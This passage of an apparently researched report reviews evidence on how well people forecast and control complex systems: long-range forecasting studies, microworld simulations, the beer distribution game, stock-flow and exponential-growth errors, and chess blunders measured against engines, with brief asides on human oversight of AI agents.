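Bernard found a way to score long-range forecasts without waiting years for the results. He chose seven experiments that had published early results, typically from about two years after the start, and whose 5-to-10-year results were due within months. Predicting the ten-year effect from the two-year results is much like forecasting eight years ahead, except that the forecasters already know about any recession or epidemic that happened in the meantime.

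*Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024), by Bernard and Philipp Schoenegger, collected 25,980 forecasts of short-run and long-run effects from 511 people. Academics and experienced forecasters both did better than lay people, but neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks. They conclude in the abstract that forecasting long-run events is extremely difficult, but don't report there how quickly accuracy fell between the short-run and long-run effects. A forecaster who barely beats the benchmarks on short-run effects has only a small advantage to lose on long-run ones.

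The experienced forecasters beat the academics on a logarithmic score, which uses the whole range of effects that a person considers possible, but Manifund reports no significant difference in the absolute error of their central guesses. The forecasters were therefore better at judging their own uncertainty, but not at predicting the effect itself. All groups were overconfident. Bernard was also overconfident about recruitment, as he had been 75% sure that he could recruit 30 top forecasters if he got the money, but he recruited fewer.

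One trial in Liberia shows how early results can mislead. In *Cognitive Behavior Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over 10 Years*, Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2022) followed 999 men involved in crime after randomly assigning them to eight weeks of group therapy, $200 in cash, both or neither. Before the ten-year survey, the researchers asked 88 scholars who had cited the one-year results to predict its findings, and 30 replied. The table shows the reduction in antisocial behaviour, in standard deviations, compared with the men who got neither.

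| Treatment | After 1 month | After 1 year | After 10 years | Average forecast for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.20 | about 0 |
| Therapy and cash | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 | about 0.08 |

The scholars had good reason to expect the effects to fade. The effect of therapy alone had shrunk within a year, and a similar programme for Chicago students had cut arrests by about half before its effect disappeared. In the gym study, only 8% of programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. Yet in Liberia, a forecast of "no change since year one" would have been more accurate than the scholars' forecasts for both treatments.

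The estimated effects far exceeded expert predictions, as Blattman and colleagues write, but the estimates are imprecise. The reported significance level for therapy with cash implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.04 to 0.45, which includes the scholars' average forecast of 0.08. The men also reported their own behaviour, and those who had been through therapy may have been more reluctant to admit to crimes. The working paper found no significant difference between the one-year and ten-year effects, but the abstract of the published article, *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023), describes the effect of therapy alone as significantly greater after ten years than after one. This trial is not enough to conclude that experts are too pessimistic about lasting effects.

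Choosing which trials to follow up can also bias estimates of how long effects last. If funders pay for a second survey mainly where the first one found a large effect, some of those effects will have been overestimated by chance. Those estimates will shrink in the second survey even if the true effect hasn't changed, making it look as though the programme's effect wore off.

Statistical predictions show more clearly how error grows, though they aren't human judgements. In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, Bernard predicted the effects of development programmes 1 to 20 years ahead from their earlier outcomes. After he corrected for bias, the noise in these predictions grew gradually and roughly in a straight line, although a curve could easily have gone undetected. He also extended the line to find when a predicted effect should be discounted to a tenth of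 its predicted value. He gives 561 years in one place and 1,600 in another, and 20 years of data can't settle which is right.

Noise that grows with the time horizon can change the choice between an early benefit and a late one. Suppose one action has a predicted benefit of 10 next year and another has a predicted benefit of 16 in twenty years. If the noise variance equals the variance of true effects for the first action and is three times as large for the second, the shrunken estimates are 5 and 4. The first action now has the higher estimate, although its raw forecast was lower.

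## People in control of simulated complex systems

None of the evidence so far comes from deliberately changing a system's complexity. A railway is more complex than a road, but it also costs more, takes longer and is backed by different politicians. Researchers can separate complexity from such differences with a microworld, a computer simulation with many linked variables that a person steers over time. They can add one variable or link, keep everything else the same, and give the simple and complicated versions to the same person. Because they know the equations, they can also calculate what any other action would have done.

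Microworlds mostly measure control, which is the ability to bring a system to a desired state through a series of actions. People can control a system without much foresight. Someone using an unfamiliar shower can find a comfortable temperature by turning the tap a little at a time, even if she couldn't have predicted what a quarter turn would do.

### Lohhausen and Tanaland

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner pioneered research on how people control simulated complex systems in the mid-1970s. His best-known simulation, Lohhausen, models a small town with more than 2,000 variables, which each participant governs as an "omnipotent mayor" (Funke, *Dealing with Dynamic Systems*). In another simulation, Tanaland, participants led an imaginary region in Africa and had to promote the health and well-being of its people, according to the blog Leadership Reverie (2022). Participants don't see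 all the information they need, the system keeps changing while they think, and some of their goals conflict. *The logic of failure* (Dörner, 1990) presents such simulations as a way to study how people form hypotheses and plan under uncertainty.

In Dörner's accounts, people who failed in Tanaland had often succeeded at first. Their improvements to medical care and farming made the population grow until it needed more food than the land could supply, and famine followed. In Lohhausen, the better mayors made more decisions, asked why things happened and tested their explanations. The worse mayors accepted their first explanation without testing it, and either jumped from one problem to the next or concentrated on a small one they could solve.

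These differences don't show which behaviour caused success. A mayor whose town is doing well has time to investigate one problem thoroughly, while a mayor facing several crises may have to jump between them. Funke (1995) points out in *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving* that the Lohhausen study also included an experiment, which people often overlook. Participants trained in strategy or tactics found the sessions helpful but governed no better than an untrained control group.

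Experience in the field didn't prevent disaster in a similar simulation called DAGU, set in a developing country. Reither tested groups of three, made up of either development advisers with about ten years of experience or volunteers just starting their first mission. The advisers were more willing to make decisions, but they relied on standard strategies and didn't adapt when conditions changed. After 20 simulated years, starvation had drastically reduced the population under both the advisers and the volunteers.

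It's hard to say how badly these people did, because such simulations usually have no known best solution. Where participants could set their own goals, researchers had to ask experts to rate the results. A famine is clearly a failure, but without a benchmark nobody knows whether a good planner could have prevented it with the information available.

### Changing one feature at a time

Funke built much smaller systems to solve this problem. In one, called SINUS, participants adjust the numbers of three imaginary creatures to steer the numbers of three others, the Gaseln, Schmorken and Sisen. They first explore the system and then try to reach given targets. Because the equations are simple and linear, Funke could compare each result with the best possible one.

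He could also change one number to make the system harder. In the basic version, the Gaseln stay constant if nobody intervenes, but in another version they grow by 10% a week on their own. A side effect occurs when one of the variables participants are trying to control affects another. For example, one such effect adds 60 Schmorken a week when there are 300 Sisen, so a participant who increases the Sisen also disturbs the Schmorken.

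Funke's team used another system, about pollution from used oil, to test the effect of prior beliefs. The team interviewed 32 students about how they thought the variables were related. One version of the system matched those beliefs, and the other reversed some of them.

The table shows how far participants were from their targets, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. The last column is the share of the variance in scores that each change accounts for, calculated from the published test statistics.

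| What Funke changed | Simplest version | Middle version | Hardest version | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables changing on their own (0, 1 or 2) | 3.86 | 3.70 | 5.18 | 24% |
| Side effects (0, 1 or 2) | 2.39 | 2.86 | 4.72 | 28% |
| Relationships contradicting prior beliefs (none or some) | 4.10 | – | 8.28 | 28% |

The first two experiments had only eight people in each group, so chance would explain about 9% of the variance on average. Funke also accepted a 10% risk of a false positive, and the result for variables changing on their own would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. The experiment on prior beliefs was larger and gives the clearest result. An engineer who assumes that a new database behaves like the old one may therefore do worse than one who knows that she doesn't understand it.

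Hundertmark, Holt and colleagues (2015) provide much stronger evidence in *System structure and cognitive ability as predictors of performance*. They had 127 students control systems with either one or two target variables, with and without feedback. In the simplest system, the output was the student's input minus a constant. With feedback added, it was twice the input minus the previous output, so the output swings up and down even when the input stays the same. All the systems had a little random noise.

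| System | Share of turns on target |
|---|---|
| One variable, no feedback | 69% |
| One variable, with feedback | 27% |
| Two variables, no feedback | 24% |
| Two variables, one with feedback | 9% |

Feedback on a single variable hurt performance about as much as doubling the number of variables. The number of variables accounted for 55% of the variance and feedback for 52%. These shares can add up to more than 100% because the measure treats each factor separately. Counting variables and links is therefore a poor way to judge how hard a system will be to control.

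The scoring rule exaggerates the effect of size, because a turn counted only if every variable was on target. Someone who keeps each of two unrelated variables on target 69% of the time will have both on target in only about 48% of turns. That would explain nearly half of the fall from 69% to 24%. The rest may have occurred because each input in the larger system affected both outputs.

Hidden structure can also make control harder. Funke reports that in a simulated shirt company called Tailorshop, participants who received a diagram of how the variables were connected did better than those who didn't. But in a later study of a different system, a diagram made no difference at first and helped only when participants moved on to a modified version. Knowing which variables are connected may not be enough to work out how to control them.

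In the fire-fighting task developed by Berndt Brehmer, participants act as fire chief and send units to fires that keep spreading while they decide. Brehmer and Allard used it to test the effects of complexity and delayed feedback, and found that delay hurt performance (see the next section). When other researchers played loud noise during the task, participants succeeded about as often but made different errors, such as sending the wrong number of units.

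These experiments use different scores and very different systems, so they can't reliably rank the features by how much they hurt performance. *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, a review of the field, finds that task complexity usually affects both performance and what people can say about the system. It also finds that no single measure of cognitive or learning style explains the results.

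### Controlling a factory without being able to predict it

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, tested whether people who can control a system can also answer questions about it. One of their tasks was a simulated sugar factory, in which participants choose the number of workers to reach a target output. The system with feedback in the experiment by Hundertmark and colleagues uses the same equation:

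output = 2 × workforce − previous output

The workforce is measured in hundreds of workers and the output in thousands of tons, and both stay between 1 and 12. If the factory has just made 6,000 tons and the manager employs 800 workers, output rises to 10,000 tons. If she changes nothing, it falls back to 6,000 and then rises to 10,000 again. To hit a target, she has to choose a workforce halfway between the previous output and the target on this scale. If the previous output was 10,000 tons and the target is 8,000, she needs 900 workers. On about two thirds of turns, a random disturbance also moves the output up or down by 1,000 tons.

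Practice made people better at controlling such systems but no better at answering questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also talked aloud while working. Across various conditions, nine out of ten correlations between control and correct answers were negative, though only one of these was statistically significant by itself.

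Researchers took Berry and Broadbent's results as evidence for two separate kinds of learning, one deliberate and easy to report and the other unconscious. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, proposed a simpler explanation. Each question was about what would happen after one of 144 possible combinations of previous output and new workforce. A good manager stays close to the target and sees the same few combinations repeatedly, while a poor one encounters more of them and can therefore answer more of the questions.

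They tested this with 38 students who ran the factory for two rounds of 30 turns. In the second round, students who had seen more combinations were on target less often (a correlation of −0.40) but answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students were right on 56% of questions about combinations they had seen and 39% of questions about other combinations. The correlation between being on target and answering correctly was only −0.10, which could easily be chance.

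A second experiment supported the explanation less well. About half of the 81 students had a new target in every round, so they saw more combinations than the others, an average of 39.5 compared with 31.1. But they answered fewer questions correctly, 8.2 out of 24 compared with 9.7. Seeing more combinations evidently wasn't enough on its own to help them learn more, perhaps because they had less chance to see each one repeatedly.

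It is also hard to tell whether knowledge is unconscious, as *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) discusses. The poor predictions matter more for foresight. After 60 turns, the students in the first experiment answered about 5 out of 12 questions correctly. Random guessing would have got about three right, because Buchner and colleagues accepted answers that were one step off. The students' skill was therefore roughly 0.2, even though they were predicting only one step ahead in a system with one short equation.

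### Learning by watching

An overseer usually watches an AI agent act instead of running the system herself. Funke describes an experiment in which 16 students explored the SINUS system and 16 others watched the results of the first group's actions. The explorers were better at controlling the system afterwards, but the observers drew somewhat more accurate diagrams of the links between its variables.

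Half the students in each group also had to predict the system's next state while learning about it. They learned the links considerably better, scoring an average of 1.02 compared with 0.57 for the other students. Writing down predictions might therefore help an overseer learn how a system works, as well as give researchers something to score.

In a later study by Berry, which Funke reviews, people who watched someone else run the sugar factory learned neither to control it nor to answer questions about it. People did learn by watching when the relationships in the task were easier to notice.

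### Other reasons for poor control

Some participants may score badly because of how researchers define success. Süß, Oberauer and Kersting found that everyone running the simulated Tailorshop company sold shirts at a loss. A manager who loses €2 on each of 1,000 shirts loses €2,000. If she cuts the loss to €1.50 per shirt and doubles her sales, she has improved both her profit margin and her sales, but her total loss rises to €3,000. When the researchers scored improvements in sales and profit margin instead, more intelligent participants did better, which they hadn't on the original score.

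Lack of practice is another possible explanation. People generally improve when they repeat a simulation, and the students in Hundertmark and colleagues' study had only 90 seconds to explore each system. An overseer who has worked with a company's software for years may do much better. But the sugar factory results suggest that experience can improve control without improving predictions.

Poor exploration seems to explain less of the difficulty in these small systems. When Hundertmark and colleagues gave students a memory task to do at the same time, the typical number of exploratory turns fell from 33 to 20, but the share of turns on target fell only from 33% to 31%. The students may still have explored badly in both conditions. Feedback makes it hard to learn by changing one input at a time, because the output also depends on its own previous value.

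People may also have the right knowledge and not use it. In *Improving dynamic decision making through training and self-reflection*, Güss and colleagues asked some participants in a fire-fighting simulation what they understood, what they didn't, and what they would do differently. These participants then did better than the others. The cover story can also affect how people make decisions. In another study, participants took longer to decide when a simulated epidemic was smallpox than when it was flu, although the underlying system was the same.

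A low control score is only weak evidence of poor foresight. In Funke's experiment with variables that changed on their own, participants controlled the system less well, but their knowledge of the links between variables didn't detectably decline. The experiment had only about a 50% chance of detecting even a large effect, so it can't show that knowledge was unaffected. A fairer way to test foresight would be to have participants predict the results of specific actions several steps ahead, and to score those predictions separately from their control.

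### Reliability, intelligence and the world outside

A 2015 meta-analysis of 62 studies found that more intelligent people tend to perform better in microworlds, with an average effect size of 0.43 (Stadler and colleagues, cited by Hundertmark and colleagues). Early studies had found little or no relationship, and some researchers concluded that intelligence tests miss an important ability, but the later evidence is against this.

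Unreliable scores may have hidden this relationship. If people do well on one run and badly on the next, their scores can't correlate strongly with anything. Hundertmark and colleagues found a score reliability of 0.42 for the small system without feedback and 0.28 for the one with feedback, where 1 would be perfect.

The study's best predictor of control was a test of whether people resist answers that seem obvious but are wrong. Test scores correlated with control at 0.45 without feedback and 0.16 with it. Correcting for the unreliable control scores raises these correlations to about 0.69 and 0.30, so measurement error alone doesn't explain the difference. Reasoning ability may help less with feedback because people learn too little about the system to reason about it. If so, choosing a clever overseer would help least with the systems that are hardest to understand.

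Nobody has settled how well microworlds represent real decisions. The development advisers may have failed in DAGU because ten years of work had taught them little about the effects of aid, or because the simulation didn't behave like a real country. In a simulation about a tribe in the Sahel, managers did better than students, but they were about 25 years older, so their advantage may not come from management experience.

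*Dynamic decision-making of airline pilots in low-fidelity simulation* (2020) used a simulation called COLDSTORE to study airline pilots' strategies, partly because ordinary training may produce skills tied to particular situations. Showing that such a test is relevant to flying would require evidence that pilots who do well in it also handle unexpected problems better in the cockpit.

More recently, Dörner and Güss classified the errors that people made in simulations of a chocolate company, a semi-nomadic tribe and a wildfire. An error that recurs in all three is unlikely to result from the design of one program. But the designers of these simulations deliberately made them hard to understand, so the errors may be much less common in ordinary work.

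## Experiments on delay, accumulation and growth

People have trouble with delayed effects, accumulation and constant-percentage growth even in systems with only one or two variables. Small experiments can test each difficulty separately.

### Ordering beer that arrives weeks later

In the beer distribution game, which MIT developed for management students, customers buy beer from a retailer, who orders from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Each week, the four players receive beer they ordered earlier, ship what their customers ordered, and decide how much more to order. Each case in stock costs a player $0.50 a week, and each case owed but not delivered costs $1.00 a week. Beer takes three to four weeks to arrive even when the supplier has enough in stock. The players aren't allowed to confer, and only the retailer sees how much the public buys.

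A simplified version with one shopkeeper shows why the delay matters. She has 12 cases in stock and wants to keep that many. Orders take three weeks to arrive, and 4 cases are due in each of the next three weeks. Sales then double from 4 to 8 cases a week and stay at 8.

Each week, a shopkeeper orders 8 cases to cover sales, plus enough to bring her stock back to 12. If she ignores the cases already on order, she reorders the same missing cases every week until they arrive. A more careful shopkeeper subtracts the cases on order, except for the 16 she needs on the way to cover future sales.

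| Week | Stock, ignoring goods on order | New order | Stock, counting goods on order | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

The first shopkeeper then orders too little for several weeks. By week 13 she owes customers 4 cases, and her stock later climbs to 40. Both shopkeepers forecast sales perfectly from the first week on, so the swings come entirely from how the first one orders.

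An overseer could make the same mistake with an AI agent that manages a website. She approves its request for more servers, but they take ten minutes to start. She sees that the site is still slow and approves the request again.

### How much players count what they have ordered

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), the working-paper version of a study published in 1989, analysed 11 games with a total of 44 players, including students and senior executives. Customers bought 4 cases a week until week 5, when demand rose to 8 cases a week and stayed there. The average team's costs were $2,028, about ten times the benchmark of $204.

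The benchmark is the lowest cost that a simple ordering rule could achieve with the same information as the players:

order = expected demand + *a* × (target − stock − *b* × goods on order)

*a* is the share of the shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and *b* is the weight given to goods on order, which is 0 for the first shopkeeper and 1 for the second. The benchmark is a little unfair to the players, because Sterman chose the rule's settings by testing them on demand that the players hadn't yet seen. The version with the lowest costs kept forecasting demand of 4 cases a week after customers had started buying 8. It kept costs low by counting goods on order in full, so good control again didn't require an accurate forecast.

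When Sterman fitted the rule to each player's orders, he found that players gave goods on order an average weight of 0.34, and only five gave them more than two thirds. One factory manager gave them no weight, ordered up to 50 cases a week and ended up with 69 in stock, just as the distributor's orders fell to about 5 a week.

The fitted rule explained 71% of the variance in an average player's orders. The rule's weights describe how players ordered, not necessarily how they thought. But the result suggests their errors were mostly systematic. When Sterman replaced the players with their own fitted rules, which removed their week-to-week inconsistency, costs fell by only about 5%. Averaging several players' decisions would therefore probably not have helped much.

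The swings grew along the supply chain. Customers never bought more than 8 cases a week, but the average peak order was 15 for retailers, 19 for wholesalers, 27 for distributors and 32 for factories.

Afterwards, Sterman asked the players to draw what they thought customers had bought. Most drew a large rise followed by a fall, and many blamed their losses on customers and said they needed better forecasts. Few suggested that their own orders had caused the swings. Sterman calls this misperception of feedback, in which people overlook how their own actions change the situation they later face. Players who blame customers will try to improve their forecasts when they need to change how they order.

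The players had some excuse, since most of them couldn't see customer demand and had to guess what their teammates would do. A distributor who expects the wholesaler to panic may have good reason to hold extra stock. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (2006), Croson and Donohue told all players the distribution of customer demand, but orders still varied more for players further up the supply chain. In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989), Sterman had each participant make investment decisions alone in a small simulated economy. Participants had full information and no time limit, but they still produced large cycles that had no outside cause.

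### Separating delay from feedback

The beer game combines delay with feedback between players, so it can't show how much each one impairs performance. Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, varied the two separately. Participants adjusted a factory's production for 30 rounds to keep its inventory near a target. Their production also influenced sales. With a feedback strength of 0.3, for instance, producing 10 more units changed sales by 3, at once or after two or four rounds. Diehl told participants the strength and the delay before each trial.

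The table gives the lowest possible cost divided by the participants' actual cost, so a perfect score is 1. It averages the conditions in which higher production raised sales with those in which it lowered them.

| Delay before production affects sales | No feedback | Feedback strength 0.3 | Feedback strength 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Two rounds | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Four rounds | – | 0.60 | 0.47 |

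Stronger feedback was clearly associated with worse scores, but longer delays made almost no difference. Only nine people completed the experiment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of delay. The delay also applied only to a side effect of production. Changes in production still affected inventory immediately, whereas a beer game player waits weeks for the main result of an order.

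Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, varied the same two features and found that stronger feedback and longer delays each worsened performance. Delay also hurt performance in Brehmer and Allard's fire-fighting task, where reports about the fires arrived late. Together, the experiments suggest that delay is harmful, but how harmful depends on whether it affects the main result of an action, a side effect or the information people receive.

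### Judging what builds up

A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the water in a bathtub. A flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves the stock. If 10 litres a minute run in and 6 run out, the tub gains 4 litres a minute. If someone turns the tap down to 8, the inflow falls but the water level keeps rising. The level starts to fall only when less water runs in than out.

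Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) gave students graphs of the water entering and leaving a bathtub and asked them to draw how the amount in the tub would change. Only 36% answered correctly.

Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, used a similar problem about a department store. A graph shows how many people enter and leave during each of 30 minutes. Two questions ask when the most people entered and when the most left, and participants can read both answers off the graph. The other two ask when the store held the most people and the fewest, which the graph does not show directly.

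| Minute | People entering | People leaving | People in the store afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 | 10 |

Entries peak in minute 2, but the store is fullest at the end of minute 3, the last minute in which more people enter than leave. Nearly everyone in the original task could read the graph, but fewer than half could say when the store was fullest. Many people assume that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows, an assumption Cronin and colleagues call the correlation heuristic. In the example, this would lead them to choose minute 2.

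Cronin and colleagues also presented the problem as bar charts, tables and text, and tested whether motivation or a more familiar context would help. They concluded that people fail to understand accumulation itself, and that the presentation format, lack of motivation and unfamiliar context did not explain the errors. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* replicated the failure with 400 participants, but also identified several variables that can influence participants' answers.

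Other researchers think the tests understate people's ability. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues that the usual presentation, especially graphs with coordinate axes, can conceal what participants understand. A graph that shows each minute separately may draw attention to single points, even though the answer depends on the whole period. In *Balancing Bathtubs in Math Class* (2005), Jensen gave parts of such problems to first-semester engineering students. Their results were largely what she expected from the high school mathematics curriculum, but many misunderstood some of the questions.

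These objections make it hard to say what share of people can't reason about accumulation. They give less reason to trust people's judgements at work, where somebody else has usually chosen the format. Suppose a dashboard shows that an AI agent now creates 50 unreviewed code changes a day, down from 80, while the team reviews 40. The backlog still grows by 10 a day, even though the falling line looks like good news. Showing the size of the backlog would prevent this mistake if the format causes it, but people who don't understand accumulation would still struggle to predict the backlog a month from now.

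### Underestimating exponential growth

Growth is exponential when a quantity increases by the same proportion in each period. Suppose an infection has reached 100 people and the total doubles every three days. Someone who sees the total rise to 200 and expects another 100 cases every three days will soon greatly underestimate it.

| Days ahead | Cases if doubling continues | Straight-line forecast | Forecast as a share of the true number |
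|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| 6 | 400 | 300 | 75% |
| 15 | 3,200 | 600 | 19% |
| 30 | 102,400 | 1,100 | 1% |

The forecaster makes the same mistake at every horizon, but it barely reduces her accuracy in the first week. A good record on short forecasts would therefore be a poor reason to trust her longer ones.

In *Misperception of exponential growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to extend series of numbers and graphs that grew exponentially. Most people's forecasts were far too low. In some conditions, two thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their answers.

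Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found the same bias in Americans' judgements of the COVID-19 pandemic in late March 2020. Participants tended to think that the virus was spreading linearly. Those who were told to avoid this error gave higher estimates of its growth and were more supportive of social distancing. Instructions may therefore be more useful than the 1975 experiments suggest, though higher estimates aren't necessarily more accurate.

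A low forecast of a real epidemic is also not always a mistake. Doubling can't continue for long, because people change their behaviour and the virus runs out of people to infect. Someone who predicts 5,000 cases in 30 days because she expects a lockdown may be closer to the truth than someone who calculates 102,400 from continued doubling. Number series avoid this problem because the pattern is known, but they don't test whether people can tell when a pattern will end.

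### Whether practice and expertise help

Most of these experiments tested people who were new to the task. Fu and Gonzalez's participants improved significantly when they played the beer game repeatedly, and Diehl's improved over their 13 trials. Poor results in a single beer game therefore don't show that people can't learn to handle delays.

People may learn only narrow skills from practice. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, participants ran the same simulated market several times. Their average performance improved, but complex feedback hurt experienced players' performance as much as beginners'. Their decisions showed that they had changed how they weighted information without gaining insight into how the market worked. People who practised running the sugar factory described in the previous section also got better at controlling it without getting better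 at predicting it.

Participants in *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002) knew what made the task complex but still couldn't cope with that complexity well, whichever of two feedback formats they received.

Delay can also make it harder to learn from results, because many actions could have caused a failure that appears weeks later. *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2009) studied this problem with simulated learners. The simulations can show how delay obstructs learning in principle, but they can't measure how much it slows down a person who can investigate each failure.

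There is little direct evidence on whether experts avoid these errors in their own work. Knowing the subject of an accumulation problem doesn't reliably help people solve it. Sterman's players included executives, though they were managing an unfamiliar business by hand. Sterman doesn't find it credible that individual managers forget what they have ordered. He thinks the problem arises across whole markets, where nobody knows what competitors have already started. If there is a shortage of 100 flats, ten developers may each build 100, even if each keeps perfect track of its own projects.

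Sterman also points out that US production of raw materials fluctuated more than production of consumer goods between 1947 and 1987, which is consistent with the beer game. The standard deviation around the trend was 6.2% for consumer goods, 6.3% for intermediate goods and 10.0% for materials. These figures are only weak evidence that managers make the same mistake as the players, because almost all of the increase occurs between intermediate goods and materials, and materials also go into machines and buildings, for which demand may be less stable than for consumer goods.

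## Chess and Go judgements checked against engines

Chess and Go let researchers check experienced people's decisions one at a time. Most participants in microworlds are beginners, but a grandmaster has spent years on a single game. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and the consequences of a move may appear dozens of moves later. Computer programs now play both games far better than any person, so researchers can also estimate what would have happened after moves a player rejected.

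### How programs judge a position

A positional evaluation is a judgement of how good a position is for each side. A chess engine (a program that plays chess) outputs its evaluation as a number, called the engine score. A score of +1.5 means White has an advantage worth about one and a half pawns. Go programs usually estimate the chance of winning instead.

Search depth is how many moves ahead a player or program looks. Suppose White's queen can capture a pawn. Judged immediately after the capture, the move scores +1. But if Black's best reply traps the queen, which is worth about nine pawns, the score falls to −8. The number of possible sequences grows quickly with depth. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are 900 sequences of two moves and 810,000 of four, so engines must stop somewhere and estimate the value of the positions they have reached.

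Engine scores are an imperfect standard for judging a player's moves. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) points out that an engine may prefer one move to another even though both lead to the same result. If a player chooses a move scored at +0.2 over one scored at +0.6, and the game is a draw either way, her choice has not affected the result.

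Endgame tablebases give the exact result of a chess position with perfect play when only a few pieces are left. Programmers start with every position in which the game is over and work backwards. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. Once they can't label any more positions as won or lost, the rest are draws.

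### Skill, time and difficulty

Anderson and colleagues used a tablebase of all chess positions with up to six pieces to check the moves played in such positions in about 200 million amateur games from an online server and a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. After removing positions that were already lost, they had 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

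They measured a position's difficulty by its "blunder potential", the share of legal moves that are blunders. Someone who moved at random would blunder exactly that often. A simple formula roughly matched how often people did:

blunder rate = *β* ÷ (*c* − (*c* − 1) × *β*)

Here *β* is the blunder potential, and *c* is how many times more likely a player is to choose any particular sound move than any particular blunder. The best-fitting *c* was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. The table shows what the formula implies, with skill measured against random moves.

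| Blunder potential | Amateurs' blunder rate | Amateurs' skill | Top players' blunder rate | Top players' skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.91 | 0.4% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 6.3% | 0.88 | 1.0% | 0.98 |
| 70% | 13.5% | 0.81 | 2.3% | 0.97 |
| 90% | 37.5% | 0.58 | 8.3% | 0.91 |

Both groups lose skill as sound moves become rarer, and the amateurs lose it faster. The difference reflects time pressure as well as expertise, because the amateurs had just three minutes each for a whole game.

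Difficulty affected blunders more than the player's rating did. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points above her opponent can expect about 0.91 points per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Among the amateurs, raising the blunder potential by 20 percentage points increased blunders more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points did. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 90% than players rated 1200 did at 30%.

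Anderson and colleagues also tried to predict individual blunders, using a sample in which half the moves were blunders. Measures of difficulty predicted 75% of cases correctly, compared with 55% for the players' ratings and 53% for the time left. Adding ratings and time to the measures of difficulty didn't improve the predictions. But among decisions made in the same position, ratings alone predicted 62% correctly, so skill still mattered.

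A player's rating could also barely help predict individual blunders and still decide most games. Suppose one player blunders in 2% of positions and another in 4%. Knowing which of them is about to move hardly helps predict whether that move will be a blunder, but over 1,000 moves the first will make about 20 blunders and the second about 40. Similarly, choosing a better reviewer may make little difference to any one decision but add up to a large difference over a year.

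The blunder rate rose sharply when players had only a few seconds left, but extra time beyond about ten seconds barely changed it. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more, even in the same position, probably because people think longest when they don't know what to do.

In some common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Anderson and colleagues could not attribute this to deliberate risk-taking, because the player to move already had a forced win and so had nothing to gain from a risk.

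There is also some evidence about consequences one step further away. When only one move was sound, players blundered more often if the mistake would be hard for the opponent to punish. When only one move was a blunder, they blundered less often if it would be hard to punish, and Anderson and colleagues don't know why.

People can partly predict when someone else will blunder. In an online quiz, 720 participants saw pairs of chess positions, with the players' ratings and remaining time, and chose the one in which White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, a skill of 0.38 against guessing. A statistical model was right 79% of the time, a skill of 0.58, but it had an unfair advantage because its main input, the blunder potential, came from the tablebase. Someone reviewing a software change has no equivalent table showing which possible changes are harmful.

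### Judging the whole position

Most chess decisions involve too many pieces for a tablebase. In one test, 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, evaluated whole positions. Stronger players were more accurate, and skill accounted for 44% of the variance in error. Simple positions were easier to evaluate than complex ones.

Players were also less accurate when one side had a large advantage, though these errors may matter less than their size suggests. A player who rates a +9 position at +5 is wrong by four pawns but still knows that White is winning. A two-pawn error in a balanced position could lead her to choose a losing plan.

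To judge a move, a player has to evaluate positions that aren't on the board yet. She can make a mistake by imagining the wrong position or by misjudging the right one. The psychologist Dennis Holding and his colleague Pfau found that strong players were better at evaluating both the current position and positions they had to anticipate.

Playing "blindfold" is harder because players can't see the board and have to remember where every piece is. Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a chess program to compare grandmasters' errors in slow, rapid and blindfold games. The grandmasters made more errors in rapid games than in slow ones, but playing rapid games blindfold made little further difference. Other researchers rechecked the rapid and blindfold games, which dated from 1993 to 1998, and counted more mistakes in the blindfold games, though the difference could have been due to chance. In games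 from 2002 to 2007, the difference was substantial. Part of the change may come from better programs, which can detect mistakes that older ones missed.

### Recognising patterns or thinking ahead

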